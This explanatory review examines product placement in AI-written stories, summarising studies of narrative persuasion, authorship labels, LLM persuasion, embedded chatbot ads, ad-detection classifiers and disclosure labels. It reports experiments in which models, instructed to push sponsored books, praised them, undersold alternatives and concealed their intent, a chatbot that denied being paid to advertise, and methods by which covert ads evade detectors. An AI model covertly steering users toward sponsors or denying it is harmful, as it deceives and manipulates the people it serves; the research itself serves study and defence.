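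The experiment used amateur writers, so it does not show that GPT-3.5 could match a novelist. AI has done better than amateurs in other comparisons. Appel and colleagues cite work by Raffloer and Green, who found that readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. AI companies have since replaced both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several times, so story apps can now buy models that write better than the ones tested.

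Recent research has turned to how a story's effect on the reader changes from one passage to the next. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026), four researchers, two of them at Netflix, trained a small model on human-written stories and stand-up routines to predict how much suspense or amusement, from 0 to 100, a reader would feel in the next passage. A larger model then writes six versions of that passage, and a third model scores them. The software keeps the version closest to the prediction and repeats the process for the following passage. If human writers usually let the tension drop after a chase, the software will favour a quieter scene, such as a conversation in a café.

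With this method, suspense and humour rose and fell in a pattern 12% to 35% closer to that of human-written stories, and the text stayed mostly coherent. In one comedy example, the unsteered model put a punchline in nearly every passage, whereas the human comedian built up to the jokes. But Li and colleagues had no readers compare the finished stories and relied instead on the scoring model, whose scores broadly matched ten people's ratings of human-written passages. When its scores for two passages differed by less than 10 points, they did not reliably predict which one people would find more suspenseful or funny.

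The researchers did not measure absorption or persuasion either. Tension is plausibly linked to both, because research that Green and Appel review found that film viewers pay closer attention at suspenseful moments. Software that estimates tension passage by passage could also help an app place mentions of a sponsor, although Li and colleagues do not propose this.

### Believing that a program is the author

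Readers react to who they think wrote a story as well as to the story itself. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) showed this in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* by giving 325 people one of two human-written stories, about a couple's last goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Before reading, some were told that the author was an AI system, and the others that it was someone called Mika J. Baker.

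Readers were less absorbed in a story when they believed that an AI system had written it. Appel and colleagues put the effects in these experiments at about 0.45, roughly twice the gap they found between ChatGPT's stories and the students'. Messingschlager and Appel thought readers would doubt that a program could write convincingly about experiences it had never had. Their second experiment, with 489 people, supports this. Believing that AI had written the story again reduced absorption in stories about everyday life but not in science fiction, where a human author has not had the experiences either.

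Chu and Liu found a similar penalty with GPT-4's stories. Readers who saw an AI label were less absorbed, argued more with the story and moved less towards the beliefs it implied, whether a person or ChatGPT had written the text.

A newer experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found no clear penalty for labelling stories as written by AI. It used two summer stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The stories were attributed to a human short-story writer, to Claude or to no one. The analysis covered 254 people. On a seven-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories scored 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically significant.

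The labels did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. Readers typically estimated 148 minutes for the human writer and 6 minutes for Claude. Those who assumed more effort enjoyed the story more. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI label, but AI enthusiasts were not.

This experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty. As a rule of thumb, an experiment that compares two groups and has a good chance of detecting a real difference needs this many people in each:

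people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Todasco and Cesare had about 80 readers per author label, enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.45. They saw a difference of about 0.14, which would take about 800 readers per label to confirm. They also didn't measure absorption or changes in belief, both of which an AI label reduced in Chu and Liu's study.

A larger experiment found no penalty, but it tested messages about public policy instead of stories. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages on questions such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and whether people thought the author was an AI model or a human expert made no significant difference. The penalty may be specific to stories, because a policy argument can be convincing whoever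 makes it, while a farewell scene depends on the reader believing in the feeling behind it. People may also have become more used to AI writing since 2022, but these experiments differ in too many ways to show that.

People who open a story app know that a program writes the stories and choose to read them anyway, so they probably resemble the enthusiasts more than the average participant in these experiments. The penalty should matter less to Harbour Coffee in a story app than to a publisher that quietly replaced its authors with AI.

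### Models against human persuaders

Much of the research on persuasion by language models concerns messages and conversations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared models with people directly, and found that the two were about equally persuasive on average. The difference was 0.02 in favour of the models, on a scale similar to Cohen's d, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

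The results varied much more between studies than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain this variation by the model, the subject and whether the exchange was a conversation. AI seemed more persuasive in conversations than in single messages, and on health than on politics. But they estimated five such comparisons from only 12 results, and the analysis also implied that the older GPT-3 models persuaded better than GPT-4, which suggests that the pattern is partly due to chance.

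Chu and Liu's study was the only one in the pool that compared stories. Its two comparisons, with 348 and 386 readers, were both about health. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model in the pool was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Models can be more persuasive than people in live conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Both the quiz takers and the human persuaders could earn extra money by succeeding. People went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. The gap was wider when the persuader pushed a wrong answer (45.7% for Claude against 35.4% for humans).

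Claude's influence faded over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. A sponsor's influence might fade in the same way among the small group of users who request hundreds of stories. The comparison may not hold, though, because quiz takers can find out that a persuader was wrong, and a pleasant scene in a café makes no claim that a reader could check.

Research on advertising is closer to the Harbour Coffee case. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) first tested ads written for people who scored high on openness to experience or on neuroticism, a tendency to worry. Among 400 participants whose personalities matched the ads, 51.1% preferred the AI-generated ad and 48.9% preferred the human expert's, a difference that chance could easily explain.

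The second experiment, with 800 people, replaced personality with four general persuasion techniques, such as appealing to authority or to what most people do. This time 59.1% preferred the AI-generated ads. The preference was strongest for ads that appealed to authority, at 63.0%. Recognising an ad as AI-generated reduced its appeal by 21.2 percentage points, but 29.4% of participants chose an AI ad despite knowing it was one.

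These figures show which of two side-by-side ads people liked better, and a better-liked ad does not necessarily sell more. The ads in the second experiment combined text with pictures, so part of the advantage may have come from the images.

### Whether it helps to write for one reader

The personality experiment shows that a model could tailor an ad about as well as an expert could. It doesn't show that tailoring works, because both ads were tailored. Testing whether tailoring works requires comparing a tailored message with a good general one, and the results of such comparisons conflict.

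Meguellati and colleagues review evidence for and against the idea that AI-written messages persuade better when tailored to the reader. Matz and colleagues (2024) found across four studies that ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 won about two thirds of the time against human opponents when it had details such as the opponent's age and sex. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), however, found no benefit from tailoring political messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise notes that large studies find little gain from tailoring over a strong general prompt.

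The two sides did not always measure the same thing. According to *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), the evidence for tailoring shows that people perceive tailored messages as more persuasive, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts measured whether readers' views changed. A message that mentions a reader's own concerns can seem well suited to them without changing their mind. *Sensed but Not Told* describes similar gaps in research on charitable giving, where changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

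Knowing a reader's age or political party may also add little, because language models already write clear, well-organised arguments for anyone. Earlier studies of tailored advertising often compared messages that matched people's personalities with mismatched ones, which makes the benefit look larger than it would against a good general message.

Finally, tailoring depends on guessing correctly. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* reports two experiments with appeals for donations. Messages that matched the reader raised more money than general ones in one experiment but not in the other. Messages aimed at the wrong sort of person did worse than general ones in both. The average benefit therefore depends on how often the sender is right:

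average gain = (share of right guesses × gain when right) − (share of wrong guesses × loss when wrong)

Suppose a right guess about the reader adds 2 points to a message's effect and a wrong one subtracts 3. Tailoring then helps on average only if more than 60% of guesses are right. A company that knows the reader's purchases may reach that level, but one that infers a personality from a few messages may not.

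A program can tailor a story to more than a reader's age or personality. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026), 31 Americans aged 61 to 82 answered questions about a healthy habit they were struggling with. Software using the model gpt-4o-mini identified the kind of support each person needed, picked a practical strategy, usually from a list of 36, and wrote a first-person story in which that strategy was the turning point. Someone who kept giving up on daily walks might read about a narrator who decides never to miss two days in a row.

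Participants found these stories more relatable and relevant than two fixed stories about eating habits. Some of this difference must have come from the subject, since a story about diet is less relevant to a person who wants to walk more. Quan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's attitudes or habits changed. A sponsor could use the same method by replacing the strategy in the story with its product, so that the product solves a problem the reader had told the app about.

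*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* reports a larger experiment that compared stories based on the reader's own experience with stories that weren't. Participants each supplied a story of their own, then rated their empathy towards stories by people and by ChatGPT.

| What ChatGPT wrote | Were readers told the author? | Empathy for the human story | Empathy for ChatGPT's story |
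|---|---|---|---|
| A story from a ready-made collection | No | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| A story from a ready-made collection | Yes | 4.10 | 3.61 |
| A new story based on the reader's own | No | 3.96 | 4.30 |
| A new story based on the reader's own | Yes | 3.93 | 4.02 |

Tailoring turned a small disadvantage into a moderate advantage (d = 0.47). When readers knew who the author was, the advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

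Meguellati and colleagues cite another study in which readers found personalised stories written by GPT-4 more engaging than general stories written by people or AI. So the evidence that tailoring makes stories more engaging is stronger than the evidence that it makes political messages more persuasive.

Whether that engagement changes behaviour is doubtful. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read personalised letters about climate change that AI had written as if from the future. The letters increased parents' emotional engagement, but the experiment found no consistent evidence that they changed what parents did. The researchers planned the analysis in advance and recruited enough people to detect a meaningful effect.

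Readers of a story app also do much of the tailoring themselves. Someone who asks for a detective story set in a rainy port gets one, with or without a sponsor. Harbour Coffee would be paying only for the added effect of fitting the brand to the reader, for example by having the detective order the reader's usual drink. None of these experiments isolates that effect.

### The experiment that is missing

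No published experiment seems to have given people an AI-written story containing a paid brand and later let them choose between products. This test would matter most to a sponsor. A shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closer than most, but it tested persuasion in a conversation with an AI assistant.

Separate findings suggest that product placement in an AI-written story would work about as well as in ordinary short fiction. Readers in earlier experiments preferred brands they had just read about, probably because a familiar name is easier to process. Reading the name is enough to produce this effect, so it shouldn't depend much on who wrote the sentence or how absorbing the story is. The effect would probably be small, and it would be larger for a new brand than for a famous one.

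The effects of absorption are harder to predict. Researchers have mostly measured beliefs that follow from a story's main events, and a café where two characters meet may not be part of those events. Absorption could also work against the sponsor. Green and Brock found that readers absorbed in a story about a murder in a mall thought stabbings more likely, so a gripping story about a murder outside a Harbour Coffee shop might make readers uneasy about the shops.

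The missing experiment would not be difficult to design. For each reader's request, the app could generate one story with Harbour Coffee and one with an unnamed café, then show one of them at random. A week later, when some of the effect had had time to fade, it could let the reader choose a free drink from either Harbour Coffee or a rival. By the rule of thumb above, detecting a d of 0.2 would take about 400 readers for each version, and a d of 0.1 about 1,600. Testing whether fitting the brand to the reader helps would need a third version.

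The usual scale for measuring absorption would need some adjustment, because every reader would get a different story. *The As-If Machine* (2026), in which people wrote their own stories with suggestions from AI, dropped the scale's questions about named characters for this reason. A story app with a few thousand regular readers could run the whole experiment as part of its normal operation, and would not have to publish the results.

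## Whether readers notice, and whether software can

Most people do not notice when a chatbot steers them towards a sponsor's product. Software trained on similar ads can find ads in chatbot answers much more reliably than people can. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers or software can spot paid brands in generated fiction, which would probably be harder for both.

### Choosing an e-book

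*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and each chose a book, which they expected to receive. Software had marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books they saw, so sponsored books suited readers no better than the rest, and somebody who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

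The study had five groups of about 400 people each. One used an ordinary search page. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each time the model searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the named books that were actually sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

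| Group | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed them first on each page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a label | Same instructions, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each book | 55.5% | 35.1% |
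| Hidden persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When sponsored books came first in the search results, people chose them 22.4% of the time, which is not significantly above the 20% expected by chance. Moving the same placement into a chat made no significant difference either. The share rose sharply when the model had instructions to persuade, and the increase did not depend significantly on which of the five models people talked to.

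Hiding the persuasive intent cut sponsored choices from 41 points above chance to 21, and the detection score also fell by about half. A sponsor worried about complaints might accept the smaller effect if it made detection less likely.

The label reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but this was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The labelled group also took part in February 2026, a few weeks after the group that saw no label, so the comparison between them is not fully randomized. The experiment therefore shows that most of the persuasion remained with a label, but it does not establish that the label had no effect.

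### Why so few people noticed

The detection score combines suspecting bias with identifying the sponsored books, and most people didn't suspect anything. In the persuasion group, 22.3% reported bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. In the hidden group, the figures were 14.6% and about 68%. Francesco Salvi told Swissinfo that fewer than one in five people noticed, which matches the persuasion group's combined score of 17.9%, though slightly more than one in five suspected something.

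The labelled group's low score, 35.1%, does not measure how many people saw the label, because the researchers asked about bias. These people had read a warning and seen the labels, but someone could see the word "Sponsored", consider it normal in a shop and answer that the chatbot had not been biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar, that people registered the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

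Participants could then keep their book or take $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, because people who had been talked into a book valued it as much as those who had chosen freely. But about two thirds of participants took $1 over a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so many of them cannot have cared much which book they had picked, and people are probably easier to steer when little is at stake.

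After this choice, the researchers explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let people choose again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, which could be due to chance, and by 3.2 points in the chat placement group. It fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, equal to roughly one in seven of those who had first kept their book. The drop was just as large in the labelled group, which suggests that people had not learned from the label what they later found objectionable.

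### Praise and faint praise

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models persuaded. They had three newer models check every book description in 1,207 conversations for 11 tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. The results closely matched those of human coders.

In the persuasion group, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. The models linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often and made plausible but uncheckable claims about their reception 43 points more often. Outright false claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points. The models added caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often and gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

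Conversations in which the model undersold the other books were the most likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored one. Lavish praise was not significantly linked to sponsored choices, probably because nearly every conversation contained it. These are correlations. The models chose their tactics in response to each person, so the people who attracted certain tactics may also have been easier to persuade. But the results suggest that shoppers on guard against exaggerated praise may need to pay more attention to how the model describes the other books.

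When the models had to hide their intent, they toned all this down. The gap in personalisation fell to 33 points, and the gap in flat descriptions from 42 to 8. In the labelled group, the models mostly behaved as they did without a label, but sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Salvi and colleagues list several limits. Nobody spent their own money, everybody chose an e-book, and each person shopped only once. Repeated use might build trust in the chatbot or make people suspicious of it. A real sponsor would also target readers likely to want its books, so it might do better than the study's sponsor, whose books were picked at random. After collecting the data, the researchers found they could not deliver the e-books and paid people the retail price instead. eBay awarded Horta Ribeiro a research grant during the project, but paid none of it before the work ended and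 had no role in the study.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reports a similar result, in which a shopping assistant running on GPT-4 steered people towards one of two products.

### Ads in everyday answers

Salvi's participants knew they were shopping. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested ads in a general chatbot in *GenAI Advertising*, an early version of *Ads that Talk Back*. They told 179 people in the United States that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants did three set tasks, such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter, followed by a task of their own. They then used the chatbot freely for a few minutes.

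One version of the chatbot had no ads, one had unlabelled ads written into its answers, and one had the same kind of ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5, making six groups of about 30. The software inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic and told the model to work it in subtly. Products appeared nearly eight times per conversation on average.

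In each group shown ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some thought the chatbot had mentioned Coursera or LinkedIn because these were popular and trustworthy. About half of those shown labelled ads didn't notice the label, and no more than four people clicked on it. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads directly, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

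People rated the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the same chatbot without ads. Some mistook the advertising links for references, which made the answers look better researched. Labelling the ads lowered every rating, though GPT-4o with labelled ads still scored above the ad-free version for credibility and helpfulness. GPT-3.5 handled the ads more clumsily, and one participant, quoted in slides on *Ads that Talk Back*, called it "more of a salesperson". With about 30 people per group, only large differences show up reliably, so the exact ranking matters less than the finding that the ads did not put people off.

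The survey mentioned advertising only after participants had rated the chatbot. Many then called embedded ads manipulative, intrusive or untrustworthy, and some said they felt angry and tricked. But people whose chatbot had shown no ads also disliked the idea, so much of this reaction was to the practice in general. Participants could sincerely like the answers they got and still dislike the thought that somebody had paid to influence them.

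Tang and colleagues put an ad into every answer that had any connection to the product. A commercial chatbot might do so less often, which would make its ads less irritating and harder to spot. Some participants noticed the ads only because they knew that ChatGPT did not behave that way. That clue has weakened since ChatGPT began to show ads, although they still appear outside its answers.

### From shopping chats to stories

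One of Tang's participants was writing a story with the chatbot when Marvel appeared in it. When asked about brands, the participant recalled the mention but didn't think the chatbot was promoting Marvel, because "It was relevant." This is only one remark, but it suggests a difference between shopping and fiction. A shopper can ask why the assistant recommends one book rather than another, while a reader expects a story to be full of details that need no justification.

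Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, suggest looking for a disclosure, an obscure brand that the model would be unlikely to know, or an abrupt change of tone or purpose. If there is no disclosure, the other two signs work poorly in fiction. A reader who has never heard of Harbour Coffee would assume that the model made up a café to suit the port. A famous brand looks like realism, since novelists have long named real shops without payment. A change of tone is also a weak clue, because a pause in a warm café is normal in a detective story.

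Readers also have less reason than shoppers to be on guard, because shoppers expect a shop to push some products, while people who ask for a detective story expect only entertainment. People can use what they know about persuasion, which researchers call persuasion knowledge, only once they recognise an attempt to persuade them. If only 22% of shoppers suspected a chatbot that was openly pushing books, probably even fewer readers would suspect a passing mention of a cup of coffee.

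The persuasion would almost certainly be weaker too. The models in the e-book experiment argued for particular books, matched them to the reader's tastes and played down the alternatives, just as the reader was about to choose. A detective story doesn't present a list of coffee shops to choose from. A writer could play down a rival by making its coffee taste burnt, but the reader would have to remember that the next time they wanted coffee. The 61.2% figure should therefore not be applied to fiction. The experiments with brands in printed short stories, which found a small effect, are a better guide to its size, while the chatbot experiments are a better guide to how rarely people notice.

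Readers of generated fiction have some advantages over readers of novels. Someone who requests variations on one story for months would see Harbour Coffee in each version and might wonder why. Readers can also change the request. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short prompts that chatbot users could add to avoid sponsored recommendations. Averaged over ten open models, the best prompt cut their rate by a factor of 47. In two OpenAI models, the rate fell to zero. Users could add the prompt without knowing whether there was a sponsor.

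Readers of fiction could similarly ask for a story without real brands. This would remove the Harbour Coffee cup if the model put the reader's request ahead of the sponsor's, which it might not do. In Tang's experiment, GPT-4o usually complied when people asked it to stop advertising, but GPT-3.5 struggled to. One person had to ask repeatedly for a cover letter without product links, and the final version still mentioned a website.

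### Teaching software to find ads

Ad blockers recognise the web addresses and scripts that deliver advertisements, so they cannot remove a brand from the middle of a sentence. Researchers have instead trained classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort text into categories. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues made an early attempt in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024). They collected 11,303 answers that Microsoft Copilot and YouChat, a chatbot that searches the web, gave to mostly commercial queries. They then used GPT-4 to produce 6,041 versions in which one sentence contained an ad.

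The classifiers learned to recognise ads from pairs of neighbouring sentences. In some pairs, GPT-4 had written an ad into one of the sentences, while the other pairs were left as the chatbot had first written them. Schmidt and colleagues kept all the ads for any one product in the same part of the data, so a classifier could not pass the test by memorising brand names.

Researchers judge such classifiers by two figures:

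precision = answers correctly flagged ÷ all answers flagged

recall = answers correctly flagged ÷ all answers that contain an ad

The better of the two classifiers, which used a small language model called MPNet, had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 on a mixed set of topics. GPT-4, which had no training for the task, had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.77. The classifiers did well partly because GPT-4, which wrote the ads, had introduced 399 of them with the words "for those who", usually when the product had little to do with the answer. A sponsor could ban that phrase with one line of instructions.

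A 2025 research competition had one task for writing ads into answers and another for detecting them. *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025) describes the first task, which was to answer web queries with ads that are hard to detect. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) presents two detectors that use only the text of the answer, which is all that an ordinary user has.

### When the advertising style changes

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested what happens when advertisers try to evade detection. They trained seven classifiers on the main part of a collection of 44,727 chatbot answers, about a third of which contained ads. For the 1,904 test answers with ads, they had models rewrite the ads in new styles, which were either overt or covert and appealed to either emotion or reason. The instructions for covert ads banned some telltale openings,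 including "for those". Newer models then wrote the same ads again.

The table shows the recall of four of the classifiers. All three columns use the same products and the same underlying answers.

| Classifier | Ads like those in training | Overt, emotional ads by newer models | Covert, rational ads by newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (looks only at which words a sentence contains) | 91% | 71% | 43% |
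| MPNet (compares neighbouring sentences) | 93% | 95% | 59% |
| ModernBERT (compares neighbouring sentences) | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| ModernBERT (judges each token in context) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Covert ads were harder to detect than overt ones for nearly every classifier, and factual ads were usually harder to detect than emotional ones, perhaps because an emotional pitch needs extra words that make it easier to spot. The best classifier labels each token as part of a product's name, an advertiser's name, other advertising text or none of these, using the whole answer as context. It missed only about 20 of the 1,904 covert, factual ads, so a good detector can still work when the style of the ads changes considerably. The random forest, which is light enough to run on a phone, missed more than half of them.

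An ad blocker has to know exactly where an ad begins and ends to remove it without damaging the surrounding text. Finding these boundaries is harder than detecting that an answer contains an ad, and even the best classifier was much worse at it. Its combined score for precision and recall on product names, advertisers and other ad text was 0.80 for familiar ads and 0.69 for covert, rational ads written by newer models.

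In real use, a larger share of warnings would also be false, because ads would be rarer than in the test, where about 31% of answers contained them. Suppose one answer in 100 contains an ad and a user reads 10,000 answers. At the rates in the test, the random forest would catch about 91 of the 100 familiar ads but wrongly flag about 530 of the 9,900 clean answers, so most of its warnings would be false. The best classifier would catch nearly all 100 and wrongly flag about 20.

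Heineking and colleagues tested only ads that a model had added to a finished answer. Such an ad leaves a break in the text because it had to fit between sentences that were already written. There is no such break when an app names the sponsor in a hidden instruction before the model starts writing, or when a system like Lin and colleagues' AdSteer raises the probability of a sponsor's words as the model writes. Heineking and colleagues plan to test their classifiers on text from a model that was given the advertiser from the start.

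Fiction would be a further change from the search answers on which the classifiers were trained. In a search answer, a warm adjective beside a product's name is suspicious, but stories use warm adjectives for all sorts of things. The classifiers might flag the hero's beloved old car and miss a product placement in which the narrator mentions a cup of Harbour Coffee without comment.

### What the text cannot prove

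Promotional language alone does not show whether anyone paid for it. Schmidt and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked their false alarms, which were answers flagged as advertising although the researchers had not put any ads in them. One classifier flagged a description of JetBlue Vacations, a travel service, because the chatbot had apparently picked up the company's promotional style from its website. Another flagged a passage about women's shorts that named no brand. Three people then judged 50 answers that GPT-4 had wrongly flagged, without knowing which they were, and a majority agreed with GPT-4 in 26 cases.

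In fiction, a paid mention and an unpaid one can be the same sentence, word for word. The text then offers only odds, which depend on how often the brand would have appeared anyway:

chance of a deal, given a mention = (D × p) ÷ (D × p + (1 − D) × q)

Here D is the share of story apps that have a deal with the brand, p is how often the brand appears in those apps' stories, and q is how often it appears in other apps' stories. Suppose that one app in ten has a deal and that the brand appears in 60% of that app's port stories. If Harbour Coffee would appear in 1% of stories without a deal, a mention means an 87% chance that the app has one. If a famous chain would appear in 40% without a deal, a mention means only a 14% chance. Readers know none of these numbers, and any single mention may have an innocent explanation, such as the reader's own request for a real café.

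Software that looks for brands has even less to detect when a sponsor pays for framing, because no sentence names a product and each one is normal in a story. In the e-book experiment, the tactics most closely linked to success were flat or discouraging remarks about the unsponsored books, which a program that searches for promotional sentences about a product would also miss.

An auditor would do better to compare many stories written with the sponsor and many written without. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, showing that a famous chain's share had risen from 40% to 60% would take about 100 stories of each kind. Showing that framing had raised the share of stories that feature coffee from 20% to 60% would take about 25 of each.

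The auditor would have difficulty getting stories written without the sponsor's influence. If the app uses a model that anyone can buy access to, the auditor could send the requests straight to that model. But the app's ordinary instructions also shape its stories, and instructions to write cosy mysteries might fill them with cafés even without a sponsor. Salvi and colleagues make the same point about shopping assistants, which outsiders can hardly audit without access to the system's objectives, constraints and logs. For a story app, the decisive evidence would be the instructions it sends to the model with each request, which readers never see.

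## What labels do

A story app could tell its readers that a brand has paid to appear. Labels like this help people recognise advertising, but most readers of labelled articles still don't realise they are reading an advertisement, and a label usually lowers their opinion of the brand only slightly. The effect depends heavily on what the label says. Telling people that a program wrote a message barely changes its influence, but in one experiment, telling people what a chatbot was trying to do halved its influence.

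### How a label should work

A label protects readers only if they see it, understand it and then use it:

share of readers who use a label = share who see it × share of those who understand it × share of those who act on it

Suppose 60% of readers see a label under a story, half of them understand that somebody paid for the café scene, and half of those who understand think less of the scene as a result. The label has then changed the opinion of only 15% of all readers.

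The last two steps are based on the theory of persuasion knowledge, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. They argued that people learn over their lives how persuasion works, and that recognising an attempt to persuade can change the meaning of what they have read. For example, a reader might think a detective is warming her hands on a cup because she is cold, then see the scene as advertising after learning that Harbour Coffee paid for the cup to appear.

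Later researchers divide persuasion knowledge into recognising that something is advertising and understanding that its purpose is to sell or to change minds. People can recognise advertising without understanding its purpose. A reader might see the word "Sponsored", work out that Harbour Coffee paid, and still not connect the payment with the barista's kindness.

### What the experiments show overall

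*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 473 results from 61 papers, which drew on 57 data sets. The papers covered many kinds of sponsored content, including product placements, branded games, advertorials and blogs. Each result is a correlation between the presence of a label and people's responses, where 0 means the label made no difference.

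The last column of the table converts each correlation into the approximate percentage of people shown a label who would score higher than the average person not shown one. A value of 50% means the label had no effect.

| Response | Correlation | Share above the average person without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.255 | 70% |
| Understanding its purpose | 0.257 | 70% |
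| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.110 | 59% |
| Liking the brand | −0.108 | 41% |
| Finding the message or its source credible | −0.132 | 39% |
| Intending to buy, or similar | −0.023 (not significant) | 48% |

Labels therefore help people recognise ads more than they help people resist them. They improve recognition moderately, make people like the brand slightly less, and have no clear effect on what people intend to do. Published and unpublished studies gave similar results, so publication bias probably doesn't explain this pattern. But the results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, and the harm to the brand was smaller in more recent studies.

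Eisend and colleagues also modelled how these responses lead to one another. A label improved understanding partly by itself and partly because people who recognise an ad are more likely to see what it is for:

0.182 (directly) + 0.255 × 0.294 (through recognition) = 0.257

In this model, recognising an ad was linked to better memory of the brand but not to a change in opinion of it. Understanding the ad's purpose was linked to a lower opinion of the brand but had no significant link to memory. A label that only gets readers to think "this is an ad" may therefore help Harbour Coffee by drawing attention to its name without making them warier. The model combines correlations from different studies, though, so it does not show what causes what, and some of its links rest on only three or four studies.

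Labels reduced liking for the brand much more when people saw them after the content (a correlation of −0.348) than at other times (−0.048). By the measure used in the table, about 23% of people who saw the label afterwards would like the brand more than the average person who saw no label, compared with 46% of those who saw it at other times. People who learn of a payment late have already formed an impression and may correct it sharply. Labels shown during the content were more strongly correlated with remembering the brand (0.228 against 0.054).

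Wording mattered too. Labels that included the word "advertising" correlated about twice as strongly with recognition as labels that did not (0.418 against 0.204). Labels that mentioned the intention to persuade correlated much more strongly with understanding than those that did not (0.449 against 0.203), although only six results involved such labels. Labels that named the brand improved people's memory of it, as expected, since the label itself is another mention.

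Most of these comparisons are between separate experiments, which also differed in other ways. The search for studies ended in December 2019, before ads appeared in ChatGPT.

### How many readers notice

Readers have to notice a label before it can affect them. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested 12 labels, which differed in wording and position, on a news page containing a paid article that quoted an executive of an invented company. Only 17 of 242 readers (7%) identified the article as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*.

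In an experiment by Wojdynski and Evans, readers were seven times as likely to recognise an ad when its label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it used phrases such as "brand voice". Only 17 readers in total recognised the ad, so that ratio is very uncertain. In a second experiment, they tracked readers' eyes. About 40% of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. Only 17% recognised the ad, so many must have looked at the label without understanding it.

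Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, repeated the test with 800 American adults and a real article about mobile banking sponsored by Bank of America. Overall, 9% of those who saw a labelled version recognised it as advertising. The share was 3.4% when the label read "partner content", 9.8% for "sponsored content" and 12.0% for "paid advertisement from" the bank. A large label on a red background raised recognition from 5.5% to 11.0%. Younger and better-educated readers were more likely to recognise the article as advertising.

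The true figures may be somewhat higher, because Amazeen and Wojdynski first asked whether there was any advertising on the page, and some people may have thought this meant only banners. A sponsor's logo beside the label may have helped a little, but *The Deceptiveness of sponsored news articles* found that a logo also made more readers mistake the label for a separate ad.

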